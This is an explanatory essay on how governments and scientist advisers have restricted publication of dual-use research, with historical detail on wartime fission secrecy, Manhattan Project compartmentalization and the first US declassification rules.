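# Scientist advisers and restrictions on publishing dual-use research

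## Ways to restrict publication and the role of scientist advisers

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. Suppose a virologist works out why a virus has begun to escape a vaccine. Vaccine makers need her result to update the vaccine, but someone who wanted to start an epidemic could use it to pick a strain that the vaccine doesn't stop. Her manuscript is finished, and she has to decide what to publish.

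Since 1939, governments have at times wanted a say in whether scientists publish dual-use research, first on nuclear fission, later on cryptography and biology, and by 2026 on artificial intelligence. Officials rarely know enough to judge the results alone, so they turn to scientist advisers, who give their judgment on policy as consultants, committee members or reviewers. Some of these advisers wrote the secrecy rules, others spent years trying to narrow them, and a few did both.

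### What a scientist can hold back

The virologist can publish part of her work and withhold the rest. It consists of the finding that the virus can escape the vaccine, the method she used to discover this, the data on which mutations matter, and a working artefact, which is the vial of the vaccine-resistant strain in her freezer. In other fields the artefact might be a bomb, a piece of code or a trained AI model.

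Knowing that a technology exists is often more useful to a rival than it seems. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of a manual for US classifiers that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, quotes a 1982 panel of the US national academies as saying that "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence". Once one country has shown that a technology works, others can spend money on it without fearing that it is impossible.

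Knowing a method that works makes development cheaper. The chapter cites a type of warhead that the United States developed for about $10 million; by one estimate, a rival who knew the successful approach could have developed it for about $2 million. Data can help even a rival that has its own, by confirming its measurements and letting it move faster. Some knowledge is hard to write down. Frank Spedding, a Manhattan Project chemist, thought the real secret of the bomb was knowing how to carry out the operations on a large scale.

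Partial disclosure can make sense. The virologist could announce the escape to alert health officials, send the list of mutations privately to vaccine makers, and keep the strain locked up. She would have to decide whom to trust with the list.

### Seven instruments

A government that wants to influence her choice has several ways to do it, and they differ a lot in whom they bind.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds |
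|---|---|---|
| Voluntary silence | The scientists who hold the result, or a journal's editors | Only those who agree |
| Classification by executive order | The President, the Vice President, agency heads and their delegates | Officials, contractors and grantees with access to the information |
| Classification by statute | Congress, by defining the category; an agency decides on release | Anyone who has the information |
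| Patent secrecy order | The head of a defence agency, through the Commissioner of Patents | The applicant and anyone else who knows of the invention |
| Contract terms | The sponsor or employer | Those who sign |
| Export controls | The Commerce and State Departments | Anyone who would send listed technology abroad or share it with a foreign person at home |
| Funding conditions | The agency that pays | Grantees and their institutions |

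Scientists can agree to withhold results without a law requiring it. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* recounts that in early 1940 a few American scientists began to keep fission results out of journals because they feared helping Nazi Germany build a weapon. However, a single laboratory that declines to join can undo such an arrangement.

Classification is a government's formal decision that only cleared people may have a piece of information. In the United States, most classification is based on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order, an authorised official may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories, the official can describe the damage its release would do, and the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. The last condition excludes the work of a virologist on a private grant. It is less clear that a federal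 grantee's work is excluded, because a grantee who believes that her own result needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Officials may not classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security", but the scope of this limit depends heavily on how they interpret "clearly".

For nuclear information, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. Anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it (a doctrine known as born secret). Officials decide only what to release. At first, release required a vote of the five-member Atomic Energy Commission, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, another chapter of the same manual. The Department of Energy later took over these decisions.

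Patent secrecy orders can bind private inventors too. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows the defence agencies any private application whose publication might harm national security. If the head of one of those agencies concludes that it would, the Commissioner must order secrecy. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, finds these remedies weak because applicants may never learn why an agency chose their invention, and the current list of topics that trigger review is classified. Nestor also argues that the orders may be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids publication in advance. Few cases reach a court,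 partly because few orders apply to private inventors. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024 and 356 new ones that year, none of them on private inventors, compared with 25 the year before. An order can also arrive after the information is already public, because patent law gives inventors some room to publish before they file, and Nestor points out that a 2013 reform widened it.

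Contracts can restrict what their signatories publish. Newly cleared staff must sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see anything classified, according to the *Sample Indoctrination Briefing*. Such agreements can require prepublication review, which is a check of a manuscript for security risks, and a research sponsor can write a similar clause into a contract with a university. Executive Order 13526 gives people with authorised access a protected way to challenge a classification they think mistaken, but the procedure doesn't cover documents under prepublication review.

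Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. The US Commerce Department lists controlled dual-use technology, the State Department lists controlled military items, and sending a listed technology abroad can require a licence. Explaining it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can also require one, because this counts as an export to the colleague's country (a "deemed export"). The controls mostly don't apply to published results or to fundamental research, which is research of the kind ordinarily published. Since 1985, US policy has left fundamental research unrestricted unless it is classified.

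Funding conditions influence scientists through the risk of losing future grants. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. For journals, the policy only suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation.

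If a private foundation funds the virologist, and she holds no clearance, files no patent application and has signed no agreement, officials can use almost none of these instruments to stop her paper. If her university takes federal life-science money, it may have to report her experiments to its main federal funder. Beyond that, officials can ask her not to publish.

### What advisers do

Scientists have often drafted the rules for deciding which topics to keep secret. In November 1945, a committee led by the physicist Richard Tolman, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, sorted the Manhattan Project's information by how much it would help science and how directly it related to weapons.

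Other advisers judge one piece of work at a time. A government or an editor gives them a manuscript and asks what an attacker could do with it. The 2026 biology policy moves this judgment to the grant proposal stage. A panel of at least five life scientists at the applicant's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a national review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.

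Advisers also argue that the rules are too broad. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Defense Department, estimated that the department would benefit from cutting the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 percent. *Toward an Open Advisory System*, a book chapter written soon after Watergate, cites that estimate as evidence that the classification system had few defenders even among insiders.

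All three jobs need people who know the field. The adviser has to say how much a paper would help a rival and how soon, and that takes someone who has done similar work. But secrecy also harms these people's own research. Scientific advances rest on many small contributions that other scientists have checked, as Quist explains, so secrecy leads laboratories to repeat each other's work and cuts them off from ideas in neighbouring fields. Quist gives the example of a 1946 decision to release wartime results in microwave electronics and computing, which reportedly widened the American lead in both.

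An official might reasonably discount scientists' advice because they have such a strong stake in openness, but somebody has to speak for the costs of secrecy. *Rethinking Classification*, from the report of a federal commission on secrecy, found that classifiers still gave more weight to the benefits of secrecy than to its costs. Scientists also don't always favor openness. Quist notes that many of them came out of the Second World War used to secret work and accepted it even for some basic research.

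Access to intelligence is a harder problem. To judge how far a paper would advance a rival, an adviser has to know where the rival stands now, and much of that knowledge is in intelligence reports. The adviser therefore needs a security clearance, which officials can revoke. They revoked Oppenheimer's in 1954, mostly on charges that earlier investigations had dismissed as relatively unimportant. According to *Toward an Open Advisory System*, many scientists believed his real offence was giving unwelcome and highly visible advice on strategic weapons.

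Officials seldom need to go that far, because they can withhold a report. Members of the Gaither committee, which studied American military preparedness for President Eisenhower, pressed for a public version without the military secrets, but Eisenhower refused. A presidential panel on the safety of underground nuclear tests recommended releasing its report, but the government kept it secret. An adviser who has promised confidentiality can't take the findings to the newspapers without giving up any chance of being heard by officials again.

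Officials have a case for keeping advice private, because people speak more freely that way and some advisers have needed protection. Physicists in the Jason group of defence consultants, for example, received threatening calls and hate mail over its work on weapons for the war in Indochina. The chapter gives this some weight but argues that the factual parts of advice should ordinarily be public. Congress moved in that direction in 1972 with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires agencies to announce committee meetings and open committee papers to inspection. The Act exempts classified matters, so it does least to open up advice on secrecy.

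### When withholding pays

The FAS manual recommends classifying information only when the gain to national security exceeds the cost to the nation. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to describe the damage from disclosure, but not to weigh it against the cost of secrecy. An older order required officials to weigh the two in some declassification decisions. Judges then began to second-guess their decisions, and the next order dropped the requirement.

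For scientific results the gain depends on lead time: how long a withheld result stays out of others' hands before they find, steal or infer it. Write *L* for the lead time and *h* for the expected harm that secrecy prevents in each year of it. Write *D* for the time the secrecy lasts and *c* for its yearly cost, both to defenders who can't use the result and to science. Withholding pays when

*h × L > c × D*.

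Here is the virologist's case with invented numbers. Suppose that publication would add a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that costs $10 billion, so *h* is $100 million a year. Secrecy costs defenders $40 million a year by slowing the repair of the vaccine, and another $20 million a year by delaying other research, so *c* is $60 million a year. Officials keep the result secret for five years.

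| Invented example | Lead time of five years | Lead time of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of five years' secrecy | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result | $200 million gain | $250 million loss |

With these numbers, the break-even point is a lead time of three years. The better choice changes because the secrecy lasts longer than the lead time. If officials lifted the secrecy as soon as attackers caught up, six months of it would cost only $30 million, and withholding would still be slightly better.

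In practice, officials often won't lift the classification in time, because they can't see when a rival has caught up. The FAS manual advises classifiers to presume that an adversary lacks the information unless there is adequate proof otherwise. Under Executive Order 13526, the default term is ten years if the official can't set an earlier date, and a leak does not end the classification automatically. The table also favors secrecy, because in the six-month case it leaves out the extra harm from the following four and a half years, when attackers would have the result and most defenders would not. How much this omission matters depends on whether defenders in the field can act on a result faster than attackers can.

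Scientist advisers are most needed for estimating *L*. The manual gives one numerical precedent. Before the Manhattan Project's leaders published an official account of the bomb in August 1945, they agreed to release anything that about 15 competent scientists could discover in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The rule suits routine measurements, where a rival knows what to look for. The lead from a radical advance should last longer, because others are less likely to stumble on it.

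There may also be several rivals, each with a different lead time. The United States kept parts of its uranium enrichment technology secret long after the Soviet Union had mastered enrichment, to slow countries that had not. Delay alone can be useful in such cases. According to the manual, secrecy and other non-proliferation measures delayed enrichment programmes in Brazil and South Africa, and some people think the delay gave opponents of nuclear weapons in both countries time to gain political control and end the programmes.

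Often nobody can estimate the lead time with confidence, so the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. Under Executive Order 13526, an official with significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified. Restricted Data, by contrast, stays secret until someone shows that it is safe to release.

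## Physicists withhold fission research, 1939–1945

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, split uranium nuclei by bombarding them with neutrons. Each split, or fission, releases a great deal of energy for a single atom, but this had no military use unless fission could keep itself going. That depended on whether a splitting nucleus releases new neutrons, and how many. Suppose each fission releases *n* neutrons and each of these has a chance *p* of splitting another nucleus. One fission then leads on average to *n × p* more. The reaction grows if this product is above one and dies out if it is below one. If the product is two, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and eighty doublings would split about a kilogram of uranium. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms, so *p* is hard to raise and a lot depends on *n*. For the reaction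 to grow, more than half the neutrons must split another nucleus if each fission releases two, but less than a third is enough if each releases three and a half.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed his campaign for secrecy from physicists' papers and interviews. While living in England, Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unreceptive, because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work (the versions he had in mind then wouldn't have) and suspected he wanted patents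 for the money.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

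On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a fission group in Paris. He warned that neutrons from fission might make bombs possible and that physicists might have to stop publishing, but he made no definite request. He said he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

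The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay printing. Once the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also thought silence would put pressure on Joliot-Curie, since the Columbia group could read French results while the French couldn't read Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, who was slow to make it.

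During the delay, Szilard's friends recruited supporters. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Halban a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that physicists could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

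Joliot-Curie answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. This was a misunderstanding, since the Washington group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which the fragments of split nuclei give off seconds later and which can't sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled an explanation, but that same day Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish.

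*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to join the pact to withhold fission research to a single letter that the *Physical Review* printed before all the Americans had joined. Weart found other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His group was more interested in industrial power than in bombs, and feared losing money for it if others published first. As far as they knew, the pact was the idea of two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics, and they doubted that everyone would stick to it. Even if everyone did, they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany.

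The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The two laboratories could therefore have kept the number of neutrons per fission secret for a while, though it is hard to say for how long. On 7 April the French sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia told the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

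The true value is about 2.5, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It convinced many physicists that the danger was real. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote jointly to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official nuclear research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

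### The Breit committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. By October, physicists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

Szilard hoped that the US government would intervene. He and Albert Einstein had helped bring about a federal Advisory Committee on Uranium, and he wrote to its chairman about how secrecy hurt young physicists, who needed publications to establish themselves. He suggested a special fund to compensate them. The committee took no action. At its meeting in late April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* in February to hold his own paper on how to build a reactor,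 and he had persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had discussed the problem of publishing fission research at length with Szilard. In April 1940, at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. The Council set up the Reference Committee that spring, with Luther Eisenhart as chairman, to cover every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium and began writing to journal editors on his own initiative.

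The Smyth Report describes the procedure. An editor who was unsure about a fission paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it to the subcommittee's five other members, including Pegram and the physicist Eugene Wigner, and asked whether the journal should publish it. He then told the editor their decision. Journals published the harmless papers, but sensitive ones circulated only among a limited number of researchers, who could still build on them. No law required journals to follow this procedure. Within a year, 237 journals across all defence-related fields had agreed to cooperate with the wider committee, according to the National Academies.

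The *Physical Review* still published one important paper, a letter of 15 June 1940 from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and identified element 93, now called neptunium. Neptunium decays into element 94, plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. A few weeks earlier Louis Turner at Princeton had worked out that a reactor could turn uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into a new element that would itself undergo fission, and Szilard had persuaded him to delay his paper. McMillan and Abelson's letter made the first step of that process public.

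British scientists working on fission protested at the publication of such a revealing result. Weart thinks the outcry helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects on a war footing. German troops were by then pursuing the remains of the French army. Within a few weeks, Breit's subcommittee fully controlled what American journals printed on fission.

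The procedure might not have caught the element 93 paper even if it had started a month earlier. Editors sent in papers when they had doubts, and McMillan and Abelson hadn't noticed that their research on new elements had anything to do with the fission problem. Someone had to know about Turner's idea, which was secret, to see the danger.

To win authors over, Breit promised that he would eventually publish their papers with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The best-known case is the discovery of plutonium. The *Physical Review* received *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, by Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, on 28 January 1941. It printed the paper in 1946, with a note giving that date and stating that the authors had withheld it voluntarily. Seaborg and McMillan still received credit for their work, sharing the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.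 Szilard had wanted to pay people because a date on an unpublished manuscript was less useful to a student looking for a first job.

It is unclear how many papers the subcommittee handled, but one indication is that John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, sent 18 withheld letters and articles to press in March 1946. His correspondence from that spring, which the journal's current editors found in their archive, appears in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Tate offered Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop publication. Condon thought more delay would only harm research, but he was nervous about what he called "spy scare hysteria" and told Tate to consult Richard Tolman, who had just finished chairing the army's declassification committee. Tolman replied that an author owned his article and that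 neither author nor editor was legally required to consult anyone. He still advised asking the army, because the papers might conflict with the Espionage Act. Tate had already warned Tolman that it was probably too late to stop the letters. Many of the papers, including those on plutonium, came out in the April issue.

### Did the silence work?

The Smyth Report calls the arrangement to withhold fission research "very successful in preventing publication", and by 1941 it clearly was. It is much harder to establish whether this slowed any country's work on a bomb.

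The best evidence that withholding research had an effect concerns graphite. Neutrons from fission move too fast to split uranium efficiently, so a reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found the absorption low enough for graphite, a form of pure carbon, to work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram had opposed secrecy as hopeless a year before, but this time he too asked Fermi to keep quiet.

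German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. The FAS manual suggests that the German programme might have gone significantly differently if its scientists had known the American result. Weart writes more cautiously that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

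Other historians doubt that the graphite error was decisive. Mark Walker, who has studied the German project's records, argues that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the trouble to impurities in the graphite in 1941, and that army officials stayed with heavy water because very pure graphite looked too expensive. If he is right, publishing the American figure would mainly have helped the Germans find the error sooner. A better moderator would also have helped them build only a reactor. To build a bomb, Germany would have had to find the money and labour for a project like the American one in the middle of a war. The American project employed tens of thousands of people, and its leaders wanted at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year alone.

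Withholding the measurement may have delayed Germany somewhat, but Germany's own mistake and its shortage of resources probably mattered more. The silence also hindered the Allies. British scientists followed the French refugees in thinking carbon was unlikely to work as a moderator, and Weart includes them among the groups that might have changed course had they known the Columbia result.

Turner's plutonium idea gives a rough sense of how long it could take others to reach a withheld result independently. He wrote his paper in May 1940. By 28 December, according to the Smyth Report, the British physicist John Cockcroft had suggested in a letter that plutonium was worth investigating. Turner's lead over other capable scientists was therefore about seven months at most, though the British had the element 93 paper to help them and had begun to exchange some information with the United States.

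The strongest evidence against the policy comes from the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals and concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin, citing the missing papers as part of his argument. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) that this was arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead. He adds that secrecy may have hidden the details, but it showed that the field was worth pursuing even during a war.

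Bellovin is relying on other people's research, and "crucial" may be too strong, because Stalin had other sources. By February 1943 American counterintelligence agents knew that the Russians were getting information from the Berkeley laboratory, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. But Flerov's reasoning was sound, and it required no secret information, only enough knowledge of the field to notice which papers were missing.

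American scientists publicly acknowledged that they were withholding research. During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret. The *Physical Review* had so little to print that it went from two issues a month to one. In 1942, TIME counted 50 papers at a physics convention that usually had 150 or more.

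Other outsiders seem to have worked out the secret too. In early 1945 seven Indian scientists on an official visit asked to tour the uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. Army security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had deduced what the Americans were doing, as any technical person might. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the episode caused alarm throughout the project's security system.

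Wartime press censors thought more carefully than the physicists had about how silence could itself draw attention. The Office of Censorship advised the army to let newspapers near the Tennessee and Washington State plants run some local stories, such as reports of court cases over land, because a total blackout would be more conspicuous. In principle, the Breit committee could have done something similar by letting through a steady trickle of dull fission papers. It did pass harmless ones at first, but as physicists moved into war work, there was soon almost nothing left to pass.

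### Secrecy inside the bomb project

Hiring physicists silenced them more thoroughly than reviewing their manuscripts did. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, recognized this early. In February 1942 the navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed some political petitions. Bush overruled the navy, arguing that scientists who might be security risks were safer inside the project, sworn to secrecy and watched, than outside it. If a bomb began to look imminent, he wrote, it might be best to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject. The next month President Roosevelt approved the project that became the Manhattan Project and required "absolute secrecy".

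Scientists inside the project were also restricted by compartmentalization, which gave each person only the information needed for his or her own job. Civilian science administrators introduced it in 1940, two years before the army took over the bomb project, though many scientists later blamed the army for it. The National Defense Research Committee, which Bush chaired, needed the armed services to trust it with military secrets, and officers doubted that professors could keep quiet. According to the FAS manual, the committee's secretary later judged that such rigid rules had been unnecessary, but thought they had probably made the services more willing to share information in the early months.

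General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, took the policy much further. His staff divided employees into small teams and barred them from discussing other teams' work. They split up factory blueprints so that no one person could see the overall design, and had plant managers spread orders for raw materials across several suppliers. The secrecy extended to members of Congress, most of whom never learned what they were funding.

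Groves defended compartmentalization on two grounds. He called it "the very heart of security", since people can't reveal what they don't know. He also believed that it made the work faster by making scientists "stick to their knitting" instead of following their curiosity into other people's problems. The second reason should be taken seriously, because fission raised many interesting questions that had nothing to do with building a bomb, and Groves put speed above everything else. He cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer to run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, against the advice of security officers, because he thought the project needed him.

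The scientists answered that the policy was slowing their work. Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had a bomb 18 months earlier. He said nobody had realised that factories could produce enough uranium-235, the form of uranium that fissions readily, because the relevant facts were kept in separate compartments. Nobody can check the 18-month figure, and Szilard was not a neutral witness. But others who got on better with the army had similar complaints. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be exempt from the restrictions. Condon, who left Los Alamos after a month, compared the policy to working "with three hands tied behind your back".

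Compartmentalization also created a safety problem, because workers who don't know what they are handling can't recognise a dangerous amount of it. The FAS manual mentions an allegation that the practice nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at one of the Tennessee uranium plants.

In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to decide what information Los Alamos could share with the Chicago laboratory, which was developing reactors, and what Chicago could share in return. They agreed to exchange only information that would help the work at both laboratories. The agreement listed permitted topics and named the people who could discuss them. It excluded production reactors, weapons and schedules from the ordinary exchange. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules were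 too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer and Teller were complaining about poor contact with the other laboratories.

Oppenheimer had more freedom inside Los Alamos. In a memo of 21 June 1943 he set out rules for sharing information within the laboratory, which Wellerstein describes as an attempt at a middle ground between Groves's approach and the full exchange that most of the scientists wanted. The best-known result was a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about problems across the whole weapon, while other employees still learned only what their jobs required. The army could tolerate this partly because the laboratory was isolated and fenced, which made talk inside it less risky. The project's leaders had chosen an isolated site because they thought information leaked from universities.

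Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, learned a substantial part of how the bomb worked and passed it to the Soviet Union from June 1945. The project's counterintelligence agents didn't learn of Soviet spying at Los Alamos until after the war. Groves could fairly have argued that Fuchs would have had less to give away under tighter compartmentalization. But his much stricter rules at Berkeley and Chicago hadn't stopped Soviet agents from getting information out, and the project found no German espionage.

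By early 1944 most of the staff had accepted compartmentalization. James Franck, a physicist who had worked on the project in Chicago, told a conference in September 1945 that the officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and had needed to be. He added that the project had lost talent, manpower and "precious time" because of the secrecy.

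## Scientists draft the first declassification rules, 1945–1954

Dropping the atomic bomb would reveal the most important fact about it, that it worked. The Manhattan Project's leaders expected many questions, so in 1944 General Groves commissioned Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist on the project, to write a history that the army could release as soon as the bomb became public knowledge.

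### The Smyth Report

People with opposite aims supported publishing an official account of the bomb project. As Smyth recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, written in 1962, some wanted citizens to understand how far the bomb had changed world politics. Others wanted to protect secrets, and thought total silence would fail because so many people had worked on such a spectacular discovery. Once the account was published, project staff would be free to talk about what was in it, and the army could punish anyone who revealed more. Groves asked Smyth to name more people in the text because, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, he feared that those who felt slighted would reveal secrets while claiming credit after the war.

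Smyth wrote the release rules with Richard Tolman. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, gives them in full. A fact had to pass three tests, and there were two ways to pass each one:

1. It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew and from the project's success.
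3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Details of how to construct a bomb stayed out in any case.

Xenon's effect on reactors was one of the secrets the tests protected. A form of this gas builds up in a running reactor and absorbs so many neutrons that it nearly prevented the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, from operating. Smyth later named the effect as one of the major secrets he had left out. It would have passed the first test easily, since any reactor physicist would find it interesting. But outsiders had little reason to guess it, and no college laboratory had a reactor powerful enough to reveal it.

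Groves also wanted to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an ordinary scientist couldn't repeat that work without materials that only the project had. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he wasn't sure how to apply this criterion, but he made the cuts. The published report has two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. It omits implosion, the Nagasaki bomb's method of squeezing plutonium with explosives. Most of what remained was basic physics, with few numerical values. Smyth warned readers in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that secrecy had affected its "general emphasis", but chemists and metallurgists still sent him angry letters for years.

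The report's release was in doubt until President Truman approved it, after both bombs had fallen. A wartime agreement required Britain's consent, and notes of a meeting on 2 August 1945, which Wellerstein found in the archives, record strong resistance from the British delegation. The report came out on 12 August. In the foreword, Groves warned readers not to ask for more information and threatened anyone who disclosed more with prosecution under the Espionage Act.

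Smyth believed that the line held, but it could bind only people who had worked on the project. At the University of Pennsylvania, a group of physicists held seminars on the report and then, as Physics Today recounts, extrapolated from it as far as they thought their knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had a book manuscript, with an introduction attacking secrecy, and had independently worked out implosion. They agreed to remove the implosion material when officials asked, and the book appeared in late 1948. Omitting implosion from the Smyth Report had delayed capable outsiders by a few months at most, and after that keeping the secret depended on their goodwill.

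Whether the report helped the Soviet Union is harder to judge. Smyth thought that publications and spies had mattered little compared with the basic principles, which physicists everywhere knew by 1940, and the certainty that a bomb could work. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But he pointed out that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb very quickly, even though the United States never released official information on that weapon.

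### The Tolman committee

The Smyth Report couldn't remain the limit on what could be published for long. Companies that had worked on the project wanted the army to declassify their reports, and scientists wanted to publish. Truman had ordered that no new information be released, and Groves was happy to leave the problem to Congress. By late October 1945 he could see that Congress would be slow, and on 2 November he appointed a Committee on Declassification.

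All seven voting members were scientists who had held senior posts in the project. Tolman chaired the committee. The others were the physicists Robert Bacher, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer and the chemists Frank Spedding and Harold Urey. An army officer served as secretary without a vote, and a five-member subcommittee advised on biology and medicine. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later helped run the system, described the committee's work in a 1950 article. Groves asked the committee how much of the project's information the army should declassify, how much of the rest the army might share with qualified people and organisations, and what rules should apply in each case.

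The committee met in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November and reported on 17 November. Its members did not believe that concealing scientific information could strengthen the country in the long term. They accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but added that "this would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. The case for secrecy therefore depended on how soon war was likely, which physicists were no better placed to predict than anyone else.

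The committee listed eight reasons for releasing information and three for withholding it. Six of the reasons for release were benefits to science or technology, including military technology. The other two concerned lead time and applied when people outside the project already largely knew the information or could easily obtain it by theory or small experiments. The reasons for withholding were harm to military security, to the American position in international talks and to the government's patents. The committee considered and rejected a further reason for release, that the information could not be kept secret. This was probably wise, because someone will eventually rediscover almost any fact about nature, so the criterion could have justified releasing nearly everything at once.

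The members then went through the project's work topic by topic and put each topic into one of three classes.

| Class | When to release | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Immediately | General-purpose instruments; fluorine chemistry; elementary theory of reactors; chemistry and physics of fission products; most medical research, including findings from Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| II | At a date that depends on international events | Nuclear properties of certain critical isotopes; theory and operation of the plants that made bomb material; theories of weapon efficiency |
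| III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design and use; stockpiles; production figures; key technological achievements |

Fluorine chemistry was in Class I because of its great value to industry, even though the project had needed it to enrich uranium. Stockpile figures were in Class III because the committee thought the President and Congress should decide how much to disclose about military policy.

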